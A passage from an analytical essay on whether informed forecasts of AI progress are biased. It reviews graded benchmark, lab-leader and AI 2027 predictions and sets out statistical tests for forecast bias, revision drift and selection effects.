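Only one of the five benchmark results fell short of this group's forecasts, whereas most should have if the group were biased towards fast progress. Two forecasts were almost exactly right, and on Cybench and OSWorld even this group expected too little. On FrontierMath, their median was less than a point from the result, while LEAP's experts, who answered months later, were about 10 points too low. The amateurs may have had some luck there, because the starting figure they saw was OpenAI's own score of about 24%. Epoch AI's highest score for the same model was 18.7%, close to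 the 19% that LEAP's panel saw.

News also affected their forecasts. Epoch AI found that respondents who answered before OpenAI released its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record from 2%, gave a median forecast about 30% below the eventual result. The median among those who answered after the release was about 10% too high.

Their one overestimate, on SWE-bench Verified, may owe something to the test. Epoch AI's post doubts that faulty problems held scores down, because other analyses had put the error rate at 5% to 10%. But OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly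 might therefore have scored only about 84%, less than the 88% that the median respondent forecast. (Some models may have scored on faulty problems anyway, because the audit also found that they had seen some of the problems in training.)

Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. Between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it on every question except revenue, where only 58% did. Only about a third of respondents gave valid ranges, and they were probably the more careful ones, but they were fairly well calibrated about benchmarks.

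These forecasts were all for one year. Someone can predict next December's test scores well and still be wrong about whether AGI will arrive by 2030, either because progress slows or because high scores turn out to mean less than they thought.

### What laboratory leaders predicted

The people who run the leading laboratories have made many claims with dates attached, and a few of the dates have passed.

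| Who, and when | Claim | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code | September 2025 | False |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI will be better than almost all humans at almost everything | End of 2027 | Open |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AGI will probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
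| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | Unemployment could reach 10–20% | May 2030 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | Something that could reasonably be called AGI, maybe in five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Open |

Both verdicts come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of predictions by the blogger Jessica Taylor, and both are somewhat debatable. AI already outperforms every human at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy, so "smarter than any single human" is hard to judge. Taylor calls Amodei's forecast false "in the relevant sense" because she doesn't think the share of lines of code is what matters.

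Amodei may also have been right about the direction but too early. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. This figure is Anthropic's own and covers only its own code. Fourteen months earlier, Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code within six months.

Other people who publicly predicted fast progress did about as badly. Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025, including those by Musk and Amodei. Ten were predictions of some kind of rapid change, and only one of these was even partly correct. One commentator thought it 60% likely that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Another expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but the best model got 37.2%. Of the two sceptical predictions, Gary Marcus's was right and Taylor's own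 was wrong.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) has a similar tally, with one success (Olympiad gold) among five settled forecasts. The failures include Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and an older prediction that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. The site names no author and chooses the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about informed forecasters in general.

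Taylor points out a similar problem with her own list, since people who expect rapid progress are more likely to make notable predictions. The responses from AI Digest's 421 respondents are better evidence of what people who follow AI believe, because everyone answered the same questions.

Some bold forecasts have done well. The AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted in 2025 that models could work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. According to METR's figures from May 2026, the length of task that Anthropic's Mythos model completes half the time is at least 16 hours, while the length it completes 80% of the time is the 3 hours and 6 minutes mentioned earlier. Whether Schrittwieser was right therefore depends on the success rate required.

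### AI 2027

The most detailed forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over programming and then advances to superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

For each measurable prediction, they compared the actual pace of progress with the pace in the scenario. Overall, they put the actual pace at about 65% of what they had predicted. They judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, including the prediction that AI agents would look impressive in demonstrations but be unreliable in practice.

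The largest benchmark shortfall they mention was in software. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, not by June as the scenario predicted.

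The authors graded their own forecasts, which could have tempted them to be generous, but they chose one of the less flattering ways to calculate the average. Because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, they averaged within categories first. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean pace of 75% and a median of 84%.

How well *AI 2027* predicted one of the most important measures, METR's 80% task length, depends on which version of its forecast is used. Task length grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical *AI 2027*-speed path from the scenario's forecasting model. But a graph published with the scenario contained an error and showed a faster path, and task length grew only 0.66 times as fast as in that graph.

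A commenter on a Second Thoughts post, apparently one of the graders, says that revenue has since moved further ahead of the scenario. The commenter also says that the grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was low mostly because the authors had changed their minds about how much AI was helping in early 2025, not because the speed-up had grown so slowly since then, as readers had thought.

A pace of 65% doesn't necessarily mean the authors were biased. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says the scenario's dates were close to what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought most likely when they started writing. But their published forecast for an AI that could do all of a top engineer's coding had a rough median of 2028. In the scenario, that AI arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take about 35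 months and arrive around March 2028, close to the median.

The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so their adjusted estimate puts the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence later, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They also say their timelines grew longer during 2025. So the scenario was too fast for 2025, but the forecasts behind it may have been only slightly too fast, or not too fast at all.

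Informed forecasters who build careful models can also greatly underestimate progress. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting and came third in the AI Digest survey, had earlier modeled AI timelines using trends in spending, hardware and algorithms. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's review of that model. According to Alexander, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computing power, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual rate was about 200%. Over five years, a given amount of computing power becomes about 4 times as effective at the first rate and 243 times as effective at the second.

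Alexander traces the error to one paper about progress on an easy task, where researchers had already found most of the improvements. Cotra had said she was least certain about this number, and had rounded it down. A few smaller errors also pushed her dates later.

### Do tests run ahead of use?

Nearly all of these results are test scores. A person could expect high scores and still think AI will change work slowly. Forecasts about AI use have a more mixed record.

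The AI Digest respondents made their biggest error on revenue, which they underestimated. This was partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' total revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The actual total a year later was $30.4 billion, almost five times as much.

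Yet the same people expected far more public concern than there was. They thought 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Some of the highest forecasts assumed that AI would soon disrupt the job market enough for people to notice. Epoch AI's post compares the mistake to one economists often complain about, in which technologists overestimate how much their technology matters to everyone else.

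Epoch AI also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks models become more impressive as quickly as people with early timelines expect, but become useful only as quickly as people with late timelines expect. Revenue doesn't fit this well, since it exceeded even what people with early timelines expected. But a company can pay for AI before it has worked out how to get much from it. The AI Futures Project cites a trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey of Anthropic's staff, the median respondent reported coding twice as fast. People's own reports are weaker evidence than a trial, though the tools had also improved by then.

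Almost no forecasts about jobs can be scored yet. LEAP's median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. Amodei's forecast for unemployment could come true as late as 2030. LEAP's earliest forecasts about driverless taxis are for 2027, when experts expect them to make 7% of ride-hailing trips, the public 5% and superforecasters 2%. Superforecasters could turn out to be closest on this measure of use, although they were the furthest off about benchmarks in 2022.

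### Do accurate people expect faster progress?

So far, the evidence doesn't show that the most accurate forecasters gave either the earliest or the latest dates. If they had given the earliest, that would be a reason to trust early dates.

The XPT compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But a risk estimate doesn't show how soon someone expects AI to advance. The accuracy score also combines questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons, so an expert who was unusually good on AI could easily be average overall.

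In LEAP's public sample, Murphy and colleagues found only weak links between people's earlier accuracy and their AI forecasts. The Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, all fell between −0.2 and 0.27, so accuracy explained at most about 7% of the variation in people's rankings on any question. Less accurate people tended to expect more of AI in drug discovery, mathematics, driverless cars and electricity use, while more accurate people tended to expect more investment in AI and more people using it for companionship.

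The AI Digest survey is the most direct comparison because it scored forecasts about AI itself. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 averaged −0.014 on the five benchmarks. Those who expected this later did slightly better, averaging 0.059. The difference is tiny on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, and chance could easily have produced it (p = 0.39).

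People with early AGI timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people with later timelines, but their forecasts were neither more nor less accurate. People can also disagree about AGI while making similar benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree largely about how much a high score shows about progress toward AGI, and another year of accurate score predictions wouldn't settle that.

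The XPT's next set of questions resolves in 2030. One of them, on AGI, depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed by then that it exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI specialists 9%, so a "yes" would surprise the superforecasters much more than the Olympiad gold medal did, and would surprise the specialists about as much as the medal did.

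## Which statistical tests could show that informed forecasts are biased?

Four statistical tests could show whether informed forecasters overestimate how fast AI will progress. None can give a firm answer yet, because few of the forecasts have known outcomes, and most of those outcomes resulted from the same handful of advances in AI.

### Do outcomes fall on both sides of the median?

Over many questions, about half the outcomes should exceed a forecaster's medians if she is unbiased. If the questions are independent, the number that do should behave like the number of heads in tosses of a fair coin. The chance that exactly k of n outcomes exceed an unbiased forecaster's medians is:

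P(k) = C(n, k) / 2ⁿ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Suppose a forecaster predicted 30 benchmark scores and 21 came in above her medians. The chance of at least 21 heads in 30 fair coin tosses is 2.1%. The chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction, which is the two-sided p-value, is about 4%, just below the usual 5% threshold. She seems to have expected too little progress. The same test would suggest she expected too much if at least 21 of the scores had fallen below her medians.

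The same arithmetic works for her ranges. If 15 of 30 outcomes fall outside her 25th–75th percentile ranges, the ranges are about the right width. But if 12 of those 15 fall above the ranges and only three below, the ranges are too low (p = 0.035).

These p-values assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI rarely are. One new training method can raise scores in mathematics, programming and computer use within months. If every pair of questions has the same correlation, ρ, then n questions are worth only this many independent ones:

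n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the outcomes of 30 questions have a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent questions is 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.3), or about 3.1. This correlation is modest, since two outcomes fall on the same side of their medians 65% of the time instead of 50%. But it raises the p-value for 21 out of 30 outcomes falling on one side from about 0.04 to about 0.5.

Asking more questions barely helps, because at that correlation even a thousand provide only as much information as 3.3 independent ones. With three independent questions, the p-value is 0.25 even if all the results fall on the same side. Getting below 0.05 takes at least six independent questions, and 30 questions are equivalent to six or more only if their correlation is below about 0.14. Nobody knows the true correlation for AI questions, and estimating it well would require several separate histories of AI progress,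 but there is only one.

AI Digest's respondents would pass this test. Four of the five benchmark results exceeded their median forecasts, which gives a p-value of 0.38 even if the benchmarks were independent. But with only five questions, they could have passed even if their forecasts were quite strongly biased in either direction.

Testing date forecasts against only the milestones that have already arrived can mislead. Suppose forecasters gave 2035 as the median year for each of 20 milestones, and an analyst ran this test in 2030. Every milestone scored would be early, so the forecasters would appear to have underestimated the speed of progress. The analyst should instead wait until 2035 and count every milestone that still hasn't arrived as late.

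### Do high forecasts go with high outcomes?

Counting outcomes above and below the median ignores the size of the errors. Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, fitted a straight line through pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = α + β × forecast + error

Mincer and Zarnowitz call forecasts unbiased if they equal the outcomes on average, and efficient if their errors don't depend on how high the forecast was. If forecasts meet both conditions, a regression of outcomes on forecasts has an intercept α of 0 and a slope β of 1. Mincer and Zarnowitz test these two values together, then separately if the forecasts fail the joint test.

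A forecaster who predicts every benchmark score 10 points too high has an intercept of −10 and a slope of 1. If the regression uses gains instead of scores, a forecaster who predicts twice the actual gain every time has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.5. Both overestimate progress, but the first should subtract 10 points from her predicted scores, while the second should halve her predicted gains.

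A slope below 1 doesn't always mean that forecasts are too high overall. Mincer and Zarnowitz examined one set of business forecasts of spending on plant and equipment between 1953 and 1962. The average forecast was $32.0 billion and the average outcome was $32.6 billion, so there was little bias. But the slope was only 0.605 because the forecasters had exaggerated the differences between good and bad years. When the forecasts were $1 billion above their usual level, spending was on average only about $0.6 billion above its usual level.

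The same forecasters made a different mistake about consumer spending, which they put $8.8 billion too low on average. To compare the two kinds of mistake, Mincer and Zarnowitz split the mean squared error into three parts:

mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − β)² × variance of forecasts + variance of what is left

For consumer spending, the average error accounted for 76% of the total. For plant and equipment, the average error accounted for 4% and the slope for 44%.

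Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, favour a related model that separates bias, information and noise. Information is the part of a forecast that varies with what happens, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcome. This separation is useful for studying AI forecasts because experts could have more information than the public and also be more biased. They would be better at judging which capabilities will arrive first, but still expect all of them too soon.

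*Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) applied the regression to quarterly surveys of economic forecasters going back to 1968, and the results were very unfavourable to their inflation forecasts. The paper also tested whether errors in one period predicted errors in the next, which would suggest that forecasters were slow to learn from their mistakes. But the surveys covered the 1970s, so part of the poor result may reflect one long period of unexpectedly high inflation. A test of AI forecasts made since 2021 would have the same problem.

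It would also have very little data. Four of AI Digest's benchmarks (SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath) have scores in percent. Regressing the final scores on the group's median forecasts gives a slope of 0.8, which suggests that the group exaggerated differences between benchmarks. Regressing the gains over the year on the forecast gains gives a slope of 2.0, which suggests that the group understated them. Neither result means much with four points, because the 95% confidence intervals run from −1.0 to 2.6 and from −0.5 to 4.5.

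It is usually better to test forecasts of gains than forecasts of score levels, because scores that start at different levels can correlate strongly with forecasts even if nobody predicted the changes. Mincer and Zarnowitz make a similar point about economic series with strong trends, where forecasts and outcomes are highly correlated almost automatically. For AGI dates, the regression can't be run until there are actual arrival dates to compare with the forecasts.

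### Do probabilities drift in a foreseeable direction?

Analysts can start looking for bias before outcomes are known by watching how forecasts change. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance that something will happen by 2030, she shouldn't expect to give it 30% next year. If she did expect that, she should already have lowered her probability. For a fixed event, the probability next year should on average equal the probability now:

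E(pₜ₊₁) = pₜ

The average change in an unbiased forecaster's probabilities should be close to zero over many independent questions. If informed forecasters overestimate the speed of progress, their probabilities will start too high and, on average, fall as deadlines approach without the events happening.

A fall in a forecaster's probability on one question is weak evidence of bias. Suppose an AI breakthrough has a 10% chance of arriving each year, which gives it a 41% chance of arriving within five years. After one year without it, four years remain and the chance is 34%. The forecaster has a 90% chance of lowering her probability by about 7 points and a 10% chance of raising it to 100%. Her expected change is zero, but in most years an observer would see only the fall.

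Large drops in a forecaster's probability are more informative than small ones. The chance that a well-founded probability of p ever falls to q before the question resolves is at most (1 − p) / (1 − q). Someone who is 90% sure that AGI will arrive by 2035 should therefore have at most a one-in-nine chance of ever dropping to 10%. If many informed forecasters made such a drop on unrelated questions, that would be good evidence that they had been too confident of fast progress. If they all dropped together on AGI, their drops would be closer to one observation than to many independent ones.

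Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, use the same principle to test whether people change their minds too much or too little. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

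E[Σ(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²] = E[p_start(1 − p_start) − p_end(1 − p_end)]

They illustrate this with two coin tosses. Before the first toss, the chance that both coins will land heads is 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the chance falls to zero and movement is 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the chance rises to 50%, then goes to 0% or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

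Suppose an AI forecaster moves from 30% to 60% after an impressive model release, returns to 30% after a disappointing one, and repeats the cycle once. Her movement over those four changes is 4 × 0.3², or 0.36, but her uncertainty hasn't fallen. One such series could be bad luck. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07, though they think the true limit is nearer 1.31. A forecaster swinging between 35% and 65% would need 23 swings to pass the proven limit, so in practice the test combines many questions.

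Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and those who revised their beliefs too much on one event tended to do so on others. But prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved by close to the right amount once the researchers removed very rapid changes.

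Too much movement suggests that people overreact to news or forget what they knew before, and too little suggests that they underreact or cling to their first impression. Neither shows that they expect AI progress too soon, and Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting drift towards one outcome. If someone's probability of AGI by 2035 fell from 90% to 10% in 40 steps of 2 points, her total movement would be only 0.016. Their measure would hardly register this steady fall, even though a bias towards expecting fast progress could produce it.

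The test may still help explain why groups disagree. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial market data, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI every day sees a lot of weak evidence, such as a slightly better benchmark score or a confident post from a researcher, while someone who rarely reads about AI may notice only major events. If the finding holds for AI timelines, close followers would change their forecasts too often and the public too little, but nobody seems to have tested this.

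### Why median dates move later

Journalists usually report changes in the median date, which can move later even if forecasters are unbiased. Suppose again that a forecaster thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year. Her median wait is 6.6 years, so at the start of 2026 her median date is in mid-2032. If 2026 passes without AGI and she learns nothing else, her median wait is still 6.6 years, so her median date moves a year later, to mid-2033.

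The size of the shift depends on the shape of the forecast. Someone certain that AGI will arrive within the next 20 years, with every year equally likely, has a median arrival date 10 years away. After a year without AGI, only 19 years remain and her median is 9.5 years away, so her median date has moved half a year later. People whose dates move later by this amount haven't necessarily become more sceptical.

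The best-known criticism of AI forecasters is that they always put AGI 20 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a "moving horizon" of roughly 15 to 25 years whenever people are asked, though it notes that the data are limited. A forecaster who each year gives AGI a 3.4% chance of arriving, if it hasn't arrived already, will always have a median 20 years away. Whether she is biased depends on whether 3.4% was reasonable. If AGI had an even chance of arriving in each 20-year period, three such periods would pass without it one time in eight, so that outcome would be some evidence of bias but far from conclusive.

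Reported dates also lack the fixed scale that probabilities have. Augenblick and Rabin show that if people report only their expected value for some quantity, any series of changes could be rational. Someone whose expected date for AGI keeps jumping between 2040 and 2060 may be overreacting, or she may think that dates centuries away are quite possible, so small changes in their probability would move her expected date a long way. Testing for overreaction would also require the variance of her forecast at each point, because movement in the expected value should match the fall in variance.

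Asking for the probability of AGI by a fixed year, and asking again every few months, would avoid most of these difficulties.

### What have recent revisions shown?

LEAP's question about AI's impact on society suits this kind of test because it has a fixed deadline of 2040. If experts had been biased towards forecasting fast progress in 2025, their later ratings should on average have fallen. Instead, they rose by 0.20 points on the ten-level scale in nine months, and the other two groups' ratings rose too. This is mild evidence against such a bias.

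The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within a point of their earlier forecast, 15% (about 40 people) raised it by more than a point, and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than a point. If they had revised independently, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in five, but they didn't, since they had all lived through the same nine months of AI news.

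The rise could also be an overreaction that later waves reverse. Researchers can't tell from one revision whether the next was predictable, but if the average kept rising wave after wave, panellists would be absorbing news too slowly. LEAP's format suits a longer test because panellists assign a probability to every level, so researchers can calculate the variance of each forecast as well as its average.

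AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers cover a longer period. They ask when "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will have a 50% chance of existing. The fourth survey took place in December 2024 but wasn't out until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, gives these results:

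| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

AI Impacts' *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. The expected wait had shrunk by that much, but six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier, to 2059. How much researchers had changed their minds depends on what they thought in 2016. If they had a particular date in mind, they moved it two years earlier. If they thought AI had the same chance of arriving every year, six years without it would have moved their forecast to 2067, so 2059 was eight years earlier than expected.

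The last two revisions are too large for this to matter much. In the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the forecast date moved five years earlier, whereas the passage of time alone would have left it unchanged or pushed it about a year later. If researchers' forecasts had been too early, they should have moved their dates later as AI fell short of their expectations. They moved them earlier three times, which suggests that the older forecasts were too late, judged by what researchers now believe. But the older forecasts may not actually have been too late, because the newer dates could be an overreaction to ChatGPT and its successors.

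The surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022, but the participants came from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, and their number rose from about 700 to 2,778. For the fourth survey, according to Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

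If the field had attracted more people who expected fast progress, the median forecast could have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind. Publication rules may have the opposite effect. The survey's organisers think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which have published less at these venues in recent years. Surveying the same people each time, as LEAP did, avoids this problem, though people can still drop out.

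Metaculus users' median forecast for AGI recently moved in the opposite direction, from 2031 in early 2025 to 2033 a year later. If we assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, the first forecast gave a 50% probability of AGI by 2031. A year without AGI would lower this to 44%, and the new median implies about 39%. So roughly half of the 11-point fall came from the passing year, and the rest came from something users learned or from a change in who was forecasting.

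If forecasters were biased towards fast progress, we would expect a longer run of such falls. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts made from about 2023 to April 2026 by Metaculus, FutureSearch itself and 13 named people, including Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Ege Erdil. Following named people removes the problem of changing samples. But these people chose when to publish, and those who have changed their minds have more reason to publish a new date than those who haven't.

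### Do specialists lean early in every field?

AI is only one technology, so another test is to see whether specialists elsewhere make the same mistake. For each field, an analyst would compare the average error of specialists with that of equally careful outsiders:

specialist lean = specialists' average error − outsiders' average error

Here, errors are in years, and a forecast that was too early counts as positive. Suppose the results for four technologies were as follows (the numbers are invented):

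| Field | Specialists' error | Outsiders' error | Specialist lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Technology B | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Technology C | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Technology D | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Specialists gave dates three years earlier than outsiders in every field, and on average their dates were 3.5 years too early. They look better informed about AI, where they were off by one year and outsiders by four, but that accuracy would then come more from AI's unusually fast progress than from anything they knew about it.

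This explanation would fail if the lean were three years in AI and zero in other fields. AI specialists might know something that outsiders don't, or AI might attract unusually optimistic people. A comparison between fields can't distinguish these possibilities without some way to vary who learns about AI. Asking every specialist about every field would help a little. AI researchers who also expected hydrogen and nuclear fusion too soon would seem to be optimistic about technology in general.

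The evidence so far covers very few fields. The XPT's results on AI and climate technology are consistent with a general lean among specialists, but the AI questions that experts did better on were about test results, while the climate questions were about cost and use. It would be fairer to compare the cost or use of both technologies, or to compare laboratory results in both fields.

Kahn and Wiener's predictions about computers and communication did much better than their other predictions, which suggests that AI might need separate treatment. A correction based on hydrogen or new medicines would push informed forecasts too late if AI behaves like other computing technologies, but it might be about right if AI's effects depend on factories, laws and clinical trials.

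This test treats each field as one observation, so a thousand forecasts about hydrogen would add little more than a hundred. If the test covered four independent fields and specialists had tended to forecast progress too early in every one, the p-value would still be 0.125. The analyst would also have to choose the fields before looking at the results, because someone who picked famous disappointments could make almost any group of experts look biased towards fast progress.

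### Which questions get scored?

The choice of questions within a field matters just as much. Suppose a group makes 100 unbiased forecasts, and 50 outcomes exceed the median forecast. If researchers are twice as likely to write about an outcome that exceeded expectations as one that fell short, two-thirds of the published comparisons will show that forecasters underestimated AI progress. If critics are more likely to collect predictions of progress that failed, the same group will look too optimistic.

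Benchmarks create a similar problem. Researchers tend to build new ones when existing ones become too easy, and lose interest in them when models approach full marks. Questions about popular benchmarks therefore tend to cover the years when scores rise fastest. Forecasters who underestimate those rises could still overestimate progress on tasks that have no benchmark, often because the tasks are hard to measure.

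Publishing the full list of questions before the outcomes are known, and scoring all of them, would remove much of this selection, but it wouldn't ensure that the questions are relevant. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note that the questions most important for policy may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly may reveal little about the long run. They recommend a mixture of questions, including clusters about early warning signs that are each strongly related to the long-range outcome but only weakly related to one another. Ten questions chosen this way could provide more evidence than 30 about similar benchmarks, because forecasting errors on them would be less likely to share a cause.

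Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest reciprocal scoring for questions that won't resolve for decades. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. Organisers can then score everyone within days, even for an event 25 years away. The idea is that the best way to predict another careful team's forecast is to think carefully about the question.

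Reciprocal scoring may reduce careless errors, but it can't detect a bias that both teams share. If both expect AGI fifteen years too early, each will predict the other's median correctly and score very well. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock regard such scores as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes, and would trust them only where they prove statistically useful, for example by predicting objective indicators.

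### When would AGI count as having arrived?

Every test of AGI forecasts also requires knowing whether AGI has arrived, which may be hard to agree on. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, which defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. In the survey, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years.

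A survey this small is weak evidence about AI researchers in general, but it shows how much the definition of AGI matters. Someone who predicted AGI by 2026 may already be right by these respondents' standard, while the median expert expects AGI in 2050 by LEAP's stricter one, if it arrives this century. An analyst could therefore conclude that informed forecasts are too late or too early depending on which definition they choose.

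Changing definitions can also distort measured revisions. Suppose a forecaster pictured AGI in 2022 as a machine that could pass any university exam, and in 2026 as one that could run a company. Her date might stay at 2040 even though she now expects every capability much sooner. A researcher testing for predictable revisions would wrongly conclude that she had ignored the news. If she instead came to accept weaker systems as AGI, her date could move earlier even though she expected each capability no sooner than before.

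Even a written definition leaves room for interpretation. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers forecast high-level machine intelligence for 2042 but the automation of every occupation for 2098. The 56-year gap is smaller than the 69-year gap in the 2023 survey, but according to Portfolio, the organisers still can't fully explain it. Until someone does, testing one forecast for bias could give the opposite result from testing the other.

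### From benchmark scores to AGI dates

Even if informed forecasters passed all four tests on benchmark questions over the next five years, their AGI dates could still be badly wrong. Those dates depend on how fast measurable abilities improve and on how much improvement AGI requires, and benchmark questions test only forecasts of the pace.

Two people could both correctly predict that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling every eight months from 3 hours at the end of 2026, yet disagree about when AGI will arrive. One thinks it will arrive when AI can complete month-long software tasks, and expects it in late 2030. The other thinks it requires completing projects that take ten working years, or 20,000 hours, and expects it in mid-2035. A third person who makes the same prediction about task length might think that no length of software task would be enough, because AGI also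 requires learning on the job. All three would receive the same score on questions about task length.

Accurate short-range benchmark forecasts would be good evidence of accuracy on long-range AGI dates only if the two kinds of accuracy were strongly correlated. Suppose both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.2. The most accurate tenth of benchmark forecasters would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on benchmarks, but only 0.35 above it on AGI dates, which is about the 64th percentile. With a correlation of 0.7, they would be at about the 89th percentile on AGI dates.

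Nobody can estimate the real correlation for AGI dates until some of the forecasts can be scored. The XPT found almost no relationship between people's accuracy over three years and their estimates of risk by 2100. This shows only that accurate people don't agree with one another about the long range any more than other people do, so their record can't be used to favour one side. They may still be better at long-range forecasting.

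Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock discuss the objection that forecasting accuracy falls quickly towards chance as the horizon lengthens. They argue that forecasting could still be extremely valuable even if it worked only one to five years ahead. They think the most useful forecasters will probably be people who keep updating short-range beliefs, rather than visionaries with a view of the distant future. If accuracy does fall that quickly, an expert could forecast next year's AI progress very well but do no better than chance on forecasts for 2050.

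When more XPT questions resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute wants to use them to test whether people who were accurate over the first few years are also accurate over five to eight years. That would give a first estimate of how quickly forecasting skill fades at longer horizons, though 2030 is still 20 years before the median expert's date for AGI.

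## What study could separate knowledge from self-selection?

Scoring forecasts can show that a group was wrong, but not why. If AI experts' predicted dates turned out to be five years too early on average, the cause could be self-selection, pressure from colleagues or sound reasoning from misleading evidence. Accurate forecasts are just as ambiguous, because people who expected fast progress before they knew anything about AI would look well informed if progress happened to be fast.

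Comparing experts with the public doesn't separate knowledge from self-selection, because experts differ from the public both in what they know and in what sort of people they are. AI Impacts points to a more useful comparison, with "random people who became well informed". Hardly anyone learns a lot about AI at random, so researchers would have to choose people at random and teach them about it.

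### A course that nobody chooses

The most direct method is an experiment in which chance decides who learns about AI. It could run as follows:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of adults, for instance by home address, and pay them to answer a survey about several technologies. The survey records their forecasts, tests what they know about AI and asks which technology they would most like to study. It doesn't mention a course.
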